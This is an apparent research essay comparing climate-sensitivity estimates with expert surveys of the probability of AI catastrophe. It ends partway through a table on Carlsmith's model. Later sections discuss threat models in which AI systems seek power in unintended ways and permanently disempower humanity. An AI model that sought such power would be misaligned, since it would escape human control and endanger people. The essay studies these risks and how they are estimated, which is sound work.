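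Almost all the narrowing was at the bottom of the range. The baseline calculation gave a 93% chance that sensitivity lay within the old range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, a 7% chance that it was higher, and a negligible chance that it was lower. The alternative prior raised the chance of a higher value to 18%. In 2013 the IPCC had given the old range at least a 66% chance, so in 2021 it could have kept that range and expressed much more confidence in it.

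The Carbon Brief guest post *Why low-end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out* converts its authors' result to the usual definition of climate sensitivity, which gives a likely range of 2.6 to 4.1 °C.

### The IPCC's range and the hot models

A year later the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. It considered the same three kinds of evidence and added a fourth, called emergent constraints. To find one, researchers look across many climate models for a link between sensitivity and something they can observe. For example, if the models that cool most in a simulated ice age also warm most when carbon dioxide doubles, evidence of how cold the ice age was helps show which models are realistic.

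Sherwood and colleagues left emergent constraints out of their baseline because they doubted that the constraints were independent of the other evidence. Including them would have moved the 66% range only from 2.6–3.9 °C to 2.7–4.0 °C. The IPCC relied on emergent constraints more. According to *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* (2024), the IPCC's strongest evidence against high climate sensitivity came from emergent constraints that drew partly on past climates.

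The IPCC assessed each kind of evidence and then agreed on a combined range by judgement, instead of running a single Bayesian calculation of its own. Its range differs from the converted result of the 2020 assessment by only 0.1 °C at each end. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two teams drew on much of the same research and shared some members, including Piers Forster, who led the IPCC chapter with Trude Storelvmo.

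The new range excluded the results of several new climate models. Sherwood and colleagues note that the previous generation of models had sensitivities from 2.1 to 4.7 °C, while the new generation had sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (2024) also finds no systematic convergence among models, even though the IPCC's range had narrowed. If the IPCC had based its range mainly on models, as it did in 1995 and 2001, it would probably have had to widen it.

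It had good reason not to. Some of the most sensitive models could not reproduce the last ice age. They cooled far too much in response to a modest drop in carbon dioxide, apparently because their clouds amplified temperature changes too strongly.

Scientists still relied heavily on models in the assessment, for example to work out how an ice age's feedbacks differ from today's. But they no longer counted a model's own sensitivity as a separate estimate of the true value. By 2021 experts had enough other evidence to explain in detail why a model with a sensitivity of 5.6 °C was probably wrong.

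### Challenges from both sides

Lewis published a lower estimate in 2022, in *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence*. He started with the same equations and input values as Sherwood and colleagues, but corrected what he saw as a mistake in how they had calculated the likelihoods and replaced their prior with one derived by a mathematical rule. He then replaced some of the inputs with newer or, in his view, better-supported values. His median was about 2.2 °C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C.

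Skeptical Science's 2025 post *Climate Sensitivity* finds the 2020 assessment reasonable and Lewis's disagreement with it unsurprising. The disagreement still shows how far the answer can move when another researcher makes different choices within the same framework. Lewis concluded that climate sensitivity remains hard to pin down and that values between 1.5 and 2 °C are quite plausible. Sherwood and colleagues had published their data and code, so critics could change one assumption at a time, which nobody could have done with the Charney panel's extra degree for high clouds.

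Hansen thinks the IPCC's new range is too low. In a 2023 draft, Hansen, Russell and colleagues compared the temperature change between ice ages and warm periods with the forcing that caused it. They found 1.2 °C of warming for each watt per square metre of forcing. Doubling CO2 adds about 4 watts per square metre, so they estimated 4.8 °C of warming per doubling, with a 95% range of 3.6 to 6.0 °C. In 2025 Hansen's group estimated about 4.5 °C.

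Estimates of climate sensitivity from past cold climates depend heavily on how cold the last ice age was. Sherwood and colleagues estimated that its coldest period was 3 to 7 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate, and judged that a sensitivity of about 2.5 °C best fit the evidence from past cold climates. They could reach a sensitivity of 6 °C only by assuming 7 °C of cooling and an ice-sheet effect less than half the usual estimate.

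The pattern effect complicates the ice-age estimates too. Sherwood and colleagues had corrected the historical record for it but not the past climates, because they lacked reliable maps of ancient sea temperatures. Cooper and colleagues made that correction for the last ice age. The large northern ice sheets cooled the oceans most at middle and high latitudes, where cooling causes especially strong amplifying feedbacks. The ice age was therefore colder than the same forcing from carbon dioxide would have made it, so an estimate of climate sensitivity that ignores this will be too high.

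With the correction, Cooper and colleagues got a median of 2.4 °C from the ice age alone and 2.9 °C (66% range 2.4 to 3.5 °C) from all the evidence together. Accounting for the pattern effect, which had raised the estimates from recent warming, lowered those from the ice age. If the correction is right, it also counts against the high values of Hansen and colleagues, which rest mainly on ice-age temperatures.

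| Estimate | Middle value | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 (converted to the usual definition) | 3.2 °C | 2.6–4.1 °C | 2.2–4.9 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3 °C | 2.5–4 °C | 2–5 °C |
| Lewis, 2022 | 2.2 °C | 1.75–2.7 °C | 1.55–3.2 °C |
| Hansen and colleagues, 2023 (ranges calculated from a bell curve) | 4.8 °C | 4.2–5.4 °C | 3.8–5.8 °C |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2024 | 2.9 °C | 2.4–3.5 °C | 2.1–4.1 °C |

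The 66% ranges of Lewis and of Hansen and colleagues do not overlap, and both middle values fall outside the IPCC's likely range. At least one of the two analyses must have underestimated the uncertainty or used poor inputs.

People still compare ranges that cover different probabilities. In *Climate Sensitivity*, a more recent overview, justdean compares Cooper's 2.1 to 4.1 °C with the IPCC's likely range and Bimpiri's newer estimate of 3 to 5 °C, and concludes that most of the serious disagreement lies between about 3 and 4 °C. But Cooper's figure is a 90% range, while the IPCC's is a 66% range. Cooper's 66% range is 2.4 to 3.5 °C, which puts more of the probability below 3 °C than the comparison implies.

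In February 2024, Sherwood and Forest judged that the distributions published in 2020 and 2021 were still approximately valid. They thought that later studies with even narrower ranges had left out important uncertainties, such as missing processes and imperfect links between what scientists can observe and what they want to know. Sherwood was defending an assessment he had led, but the warning fits a long record of individual studies whose ranges were too narrow.

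The IPCC has not formally reassessed its climate sensitivity range since 2021. Cooper and colleagues' estimate suggests that the upper end could come down, while Lewis would shift the whole range down and Hansen would shift it up. The lower end is harder to reduce than it was in 2013, because returning it to 1.5 °C would now require scientists to explain away the evidence from clouds and past climates as well as the historical record.

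## What chance of catastrophe do AI experts give, and how far does the answer depend on the question?

Surveys of AI researchers have produced a figure even steadier than the climate range. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Medians from other groups, who were asked similar-sounding questions, range from 2% to about 50%. These groups disagree about AI, but they also answered different questions in different formats, and some consisted largely of people who were already worried.

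### Three surveys with the same median

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has led the survey four times. The organisers invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six AI venues in 2023. The survey had 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The organisers asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, better and cheaper than people at every task, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

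| Survey | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" | Year by which such AI has a 50% chance of existing | Answers about the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 9% | 2061 | 259 |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 2060 | 461 |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 2047 | 1,714 |

Most of these figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2016 mean comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

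Opinion also changed in ways the median doesn't show. The mean rose and then fell, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. So researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner while worrying slightly less about how it would turn out. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the original two conferences answered very similarly to the full sample, so the new venues probably don't explain the fall.

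Round numbers help explain why the median stayed at 5%. In 2023, about 42% of respondents answered less than 5%, about 20% answered between 5% and just under 10%, and 38% answered 10% or more. Most of the middle group presumably wrote exactly 5%. The median stays at 5% as long as the median respondent is one of them, even if many others change their answers. In 2022, when 48% had answered 10% or more, a few more answers that high would have raised the median, probably straight to 10%. The IPCC's habit of giving its climate sensitivity range in half-degree steps had a similar effect.

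In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to 524 researchers from the same two conferences and got a lower median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. They reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so it is unclear whether opinion had really dipped.

Grace also ran the survey in 2024. AI Impacts promises the results soon in its *FAQ*, but they do not seem to be public yet, so the latest published answers in the series date from October 2023, which is a long time ago in this field.

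### Why a steady 5% does not prove anchoring

The surveys can't show that researchers keep answering 5% because they have seen the number before, though the history of climate sensitivity might suggest it. The main reason is that respondents are told to assume that advanced AI will exist. Someone who thinks such AI has a 5% chance of ending very badly, whenever it arrives, has no reason to change that answer when the expected date moves from 2060 to 2047.

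The arrival date could still affect risk estimates indirectly. An earlier arrival leaves less time to work out how to make AI safe, which should raise the estimates. It also makes advanced AI more likely to resemble today's systems, and researchers who find those systems fairly manageable might lower their estimates. The two effects could roughly cancel out across thousands of people.

A question with a near deadline would have been more revealing. Suppose a respondent thinks that high-level machine intelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. If it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, the chance of a catastrophe by 2060 is about 5%. If the 50% date is 2047 instead, the chance of a catastrophe by 2060 must be higher. A respondent who moved the arrival date to 2047 but gave the same probability of catastrophe by 2060 would need to explain why.

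In 2023 the organisers asked for the first time about extinction within a fixed period, so there is no earlier answer to compare. The period was 100 years, and both 2047 and 2060 fall well within it, so even a large change in the expected date would have made little difference to the answer.

Respondents could have seen the earlier 5% median. The invitations linked to past surveys, AI Impacts' page about the 2022 survey gives the figure in its summary, and newspapers repeated it. Grace doubts that the links had much influence, because the linked pages do not put extinction first. The people who answered in 2016 also had no earlier wave to copy, so the first 5% must have come from somewhere else. The organisers could test whether the published figure affects later answers by showing it to a random half of respondents before asking the question.

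### Three versions of the extinction question

Almost every respondent in 2023 also answered the more direct question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each person received one of three versions at random. The table combines figures from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and Grace and colleagues.

| What the outcome had to involve | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
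|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second version describes only one way AI could cause the outcome in the first, so it cannot be more probable. Yet its median was twice as high. The same thing had happened in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version. AI Impacts suggested then that the difference could be noise, or that a specific story can seem more likely than a general one because it is easier to picture.

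The 2023 results make noise a less convincing explanation. If answers to both versions were about equally spread out, the 3.2-point gap between the means is roughly three times its standard error, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Naming a cause probably did raise people's estimates. But the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. The share of people who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, which was just enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

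The 100-year limit made less difference. The mean fell by about two points and the median stayed the same. Either researchers expect most of the danger to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

The discrepancy is bigger between these questions and the one about long-run effects. People from the same sample gave a mean of 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because "extremely bad" can include disasters other than extinction, and because that question assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should make a disaster caused by AI more likely.

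The answer format may explain the difference. In the first question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so every percentage point they gave to extinction had to come from a better outcome. In the second, they could write any number without considering the alternatives. Some may also have thought that humans could permanently lose power without the outcome being extremely bad.

The wording also strongly affected the expected dates. The organisers asked half of the respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and the other half when it would reach certain probabilities. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, better and more cheaply than people.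 Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, about 70 years later than the forecast for tasks. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two events should happen at around the same time.

Although these gaps are much larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys, the trend is more trustworthy than any one of the dates. The organisers used nearly the same wordings in the same proportions each time, so a bias that applied equally in both years would not have caused the shift. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

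Little of this detail reached the public. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that the headlines in January 2024 all reported, in varying words, that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. The headlines also presented the middle of a very wide range of answers as the researchers' collective view.

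### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known wording effect was among members of the public. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that college graduates gave a median of 5% when it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when it asked for the chance in the form "1 in X" after giving examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace and colleagues describe a similar gap, of almost six orders of magnitude, for the risk from AI.

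The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The format could have had an effect because people who answer in percentages tend to think of whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. In the other format, they can make a risk ten times smaller by adding a zero. The lightning figure may also have worked as an anchor, like the wheel in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, by suggesting that extinction belongs among extremely rare events.

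If AI researchers respond in the same way, a 5% from them might also stand for something tiny. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this:

- Someone who really believes in a chance of 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many researchers gave much higher answers, such as 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that these also stand for tiny numbers.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have probably met other examples of small risks, give similar or higher estimates.
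- Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

The first argument is weaker than it looks because the college graduates could choose the same whole numbers, yet their median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. The argument from the higher answers is better, although it would be more persuasive if the same had not been possible among the graduates. Researchers also have more practice with numbers than the general public, which may make them less sensitive to the format. No one has tested this, though it would be easy to give a random group of researchers the "1 in X" version.

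Until someone does, neither answer should be treated as the graduates' real opinion. Most had probably never thought about the chance of extinction before, and they formed an estimate from whatever cues the question contained.

### Conditions, thresholds and a misread question

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), answers more tightly defined questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's members as top AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. In the ninth LEAP survey, described earlier and held in 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The table gives the median expert's answers.

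| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100 in the forecasts, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would grow large enough to meet the definition. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a larger one happened.

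The size of the event matters even more. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, without any condition on the speed of progress, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. A newspaper could truthfully report from the same survey that experts think an AI disaster by 2050 is likely or that they think it is very unlikely, depending on the size of disaster it chose.

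Combining the 2% and the 10% into one estimate for 2100 requires knowing how likely the experts think slow and rapid progress are. If each had a 50% chance, for example, the combined estimate would be 6%. The institute seemed to have published these probabilities in 2025, when *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

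But the institute had asked the panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress, so their answers were not the probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would correctly answer 23% for rapid progress.

Suppose a panellist sees a 51% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid in 2030, and a 49% chance that nobody will. Asked what share of the panel will call it rapid, the panellist could reasonably answer 51%, the probability-weighted average, or 100%, the more likely outcome. The predicted share is a reliable guide to the probability of rapid progress only if the panel will be unanimous and panellists answer with an average.

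The institute asked this unusual question because nobody can objectively settle whether progress was "rapid", but anyone can count how many panellists say it was, so the institute can reward accurate predictions. After readers pointed out the mistake, it corrected the report by early December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The same number now had a different meaning, much as the meaning of the 1.5 to 4.5 °C climate sensitivity range changed over several decades.

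Critics also objected that the slow scenario was not very slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and panellists who expected less had no slower scenario to choose. A researcher at the institute replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If the ninth survey described slow progress in a similar way, those panellists would have understood its 2% as the risk if AI hardly improves further, while others would have understood it as the risk after several more years of substantial progress.

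The 2025 answers would be a poor guide to current odds anyway. By the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers with working email addresses answered the 2023 survey. That is normal for a survey of its size, but the views of the other 85% are unknown. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, the organisers paid respondents $50, sent several reminders, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

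They also compared 369 people who had answered with 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among those who answered, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of the field. Researchers who had studied in Asia were also less likely to answer, and they gave a higher median chance of extinction or disempowerment (10%), so their absence would have lowered the overall estimate.

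About 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if all the missing answers came from the least worried people.

This calculation covers only people who opened the survey and answered something, but a rougher one shows how much the others could matter. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done so, the median for the whole group would be below 5%. None of the checks can rule out a difference of only nine percentage points between the two groups. But the checks do make it hard to believe that the typical researcher thinks the risk is practically zero.

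Grace's best evidence against a strong bias comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined because of strong views, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about these effects a lot. Thinking about the risk may lead people to take it more seriously, or worried people may think about it more. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

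This problem is much greater in a survey of people who work on the risk. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers included leaders of AI safety organisations. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

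This median is five times that of the AI researchers, but as the organisers acknowledged, most people at the summit had chosen their careers because they thought the danger was serious. A survey of volcanologists who live beside a particular volcano would have the opposite problem, since those most worried about an eruption would have moved away. Both groups may know more than anyone else, but their opinions affected whether they were in the sample.

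The summit's question also differed in that it set a deadline of 2100 and did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered plague could count. The people answering it disagreed about what it meant. One thought that a future with AI in charge would not count as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Two people who both answered 25% could therefore expect quite different outcomes.

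The summit survey may also help explain why the researchers' median risk estimate stayed at 5%. Its respondents gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in the dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With 59 respondents, that correlation could easily be partly chance. If dates and risks are so weakly related even among people who think about both professionally, it is less surprising that the researchers' median risk stayed the same when their dates shifted by 13 years.

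The highest estimates come from an audience at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the discussion. The survey used the first of the three extinction questions but asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median among 89 people was in the 40 to 60% range, compared with the AI researchers' median of 5% for nearly the same question.

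Most of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend such a talk. The added assumption would also raise the estimates of anyone who expects governments to intervene. The answer format may have contributed too. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, and the middle one was 40 to 60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". More than half of the AI researchers had given answers below 10%, which would all have fallen into the first two ranges. A person with no firm opinion may see the middle option as the moderate one.

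The talk and discussion lasted about an hour, and afterwards the median was in the 60 to 80% range. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. But the result suggests that many people's estimates are not very stable and depend a lot on what they have heard just before answering.

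### What language models answer

AI systems gave the most uniform answers. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of the three extinction questions. The table compares their answers with those of the researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

| | AI researchers | Language models |
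|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0 to 70% | 3.5 to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The close agreement among these 241 estimates is less impressive than it would ordinarily be, because language models learn from much of the same writing, including newspaper reports of the researchers' surveys. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat a kind of average of what people have written, modified by the training developers use to shape their behaviour. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Similarly, climate models can agree closely because they share a mistake about clouds.

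The models answered 10%, whereas an exact copy of the best-known survey result would have been 5%. Their answer may be a compromise between the researchers' median and mean, or between that survey and the higher estimates of people who write about AI risk. It is also a convenient round number.

Newer models agree even more closely than older ones. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. The average estimate did not change significantly with release date. Agreement may have increased because developers used more of the same training data or trained their models in increasingly similar ways.

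Some of the results do not look like copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Giving models more time to reason hardly changed their best estimates but raised the upper limits of their ranges. Kauk considers whether capable models base their answers partly on knowledge of their own abilities, but the results do not show this. A better test would be to train a model without published estimates and see whether it still answers 10%.

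The models could also influence later surveys. A respondent who consults any chatbot before answering will probably see a figure near 10%, and may mistake it for a consensus among human experts, who have never reached one. Survey organisers will have to ask whether respondents consulted a language model, just as they would want to know whether respondents had seen the last survey's results.

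## Can an AI catastrophe probability be estimated as a physical quantity is?

Climate scientists eventually narrowed their range for climate sensitivity by checking it against cloud observations, recent warming and past climates. Estimates of AI risk are harder to narrow because people's decisions affect the chance of a catastrophe, there are no past AI catastrophes to study, and forecasters have no agreed model of how one would happen.

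New evidence should also affect the two estimates differently. The range for climate sensitivity should shrink around the true value as scientists learn more. A catastrophe either happens or does not, so a well-informed forecaster's probability should usually end up near 0 or 100%. If every expert settled on 5%, they might still know no more than before about what will happen.

### A risk that depends on the response

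Climate sensitivity does not depend on how much fuel people burn, and publishing a high estimate does not change it. A high estimate of AI risk could lower the risk by leading governments to regulate AI or companies to spend more on safety. If governments or companies acted on an estimate of 20% and no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether the estimate had been too high or the precautions had worked.

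Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these estimates. One of their readers added that the estimates depend on how people are expected to respond to the risk. If everyone were certain that people would deflect any large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but cancelling the deflection programme on that basis would be a mistake. The reader argued that forecasters should therefore estimate the risk without any human response. They can do roughly this for climate change by imagining that nobody tries to cut emissions. But without human activity there would be no AI, and companies make AI more controllable partly because customers want products that do what they ask. The reader concluded that AI risk has no clear baseline,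 which makes the probabilities useless.

A government choosing between two policies needs a risk estimate under each, not an estimate for a world without safety work. A forecaster might give a 10% chance of catastrophe under current law and 6% under a particular licensing rule. Nobody could observe both outcomes, but the difference between the two figures would show how much the forecaster thinks the rule would reduce the risk.

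### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a reliable model or personal judgement backed by a good record. They argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder for political events, and harder still for AI. People have compared human extinction by AI to the industrial revolution, accidents that killed many people and the extinction of animal species. None of these comparisons shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

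This is a good objection to calculating the risk from past frequencies. But climate scientists don't have a large sample of similar planets either. They can learn from an ice age because they can use physics to relate its causes and feedbacks to those of a warmer world. The lack of an accepted theory is therefore a bigger problem for AI forecasters than the lack of past cases.

Astronomers can use theory to extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Scientists have also used data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky enough to ruin global agriculture. By contrast, some AI forecasters estimate how much computation the human brain performs and assume that a machine would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions much weaker than the ones behind the asteroid estimates.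 The AI assumptions also provide no information about whether people would lose control of the machine.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain why the methods used for nuclear reactors are hard to apply to AI. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail and estimate the probability of each, but a general-purpose AI can fail in many ways that nobody has listed. Experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers to put in them. Lewis and Sherwood disagreed about climate sensitivity, but they could start from the same equations.

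Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about forecasting records is less convincing. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never answers below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that, under a common logarithmic scoring rule, each forecaster would need to make about 100 million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

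The number is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. A rough calculation with the other assumptions unchanged gives about 100,000 questions, of which only about 1,000 would concern such rare events. Extreme exaggeration would show up sooner. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none happens is only about 5%.

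So we could in principle detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating small risks, although few people have answered hundreds of questions about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that someone who is good at predicting elections, or even rare events, may have no special ability to judge the risk from AI.

Another worry is that published estimates will influence later ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers because it could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts. In a repeat of the tournament, forecasters could start from the published medians and make only small adjustments. Their answers would then move closer together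 without any new evidence, as measurements of the speed of light once clustered around a wrong value.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that current estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is powerful are more likely to work on it and people who fear it are more likely to forecast it. They accept that there are also reasons for estimates to be too low but do not examine them. They think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must first justify the estimate behind the restriction. Someone could accept this political principle about who has to provide evidence and still believe that the risk is high.

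### The replies

Governments cannot avoid acting on some view of the risk. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and might prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. Judged only by these costs, the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as though the reduction is smaller. To decide, it must judge whether the reduction exceeds 0.1 points, but it does not need a precise probability.

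Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which works as long as such policies are enough. Another reader asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high, and how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024) similarly asks how much restrictions would increase it. Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor also have a view of the probabilities but have not put numbers on it.

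Hickman also argues that people can see disagreements in numbers that they would miss in words. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out in their essay that people also interpret numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower, but they could see how far they disagreed with Khan only because she had given a number.

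People can also use numbers to check whether their beliefs fit together. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would become more concerned if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%.

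The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it happens imply a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. The sceptic must either raise the total or lower the estimated chance of catastrophe after the attack. The worried person's numbers are consistent if the risk falls to about 9.2% without the attack. Both people can check their numbers for consistency without waiting for a catastrophe, and they will find out much sooner whether the attack happens.

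### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the whole question in this way. Carlsmith then worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, and was considering AI systems that could do three things:

- outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion
- make and carry out plans
- understand what they could gain from having power over people

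Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, such systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of value in humanity's possible futures. He divided the path to catastrophe into steps, gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened, and multiplied these probabilities to get the chance of the whole sequence.

Open Philanthropy collected numbers from a dozen reviewers. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives most of these numbers alongside the reviewers' comments. Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same steps to superforecasters, and Carlsmith discussed their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table includes two reviewers with very different views, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

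| Step by 2070, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
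| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
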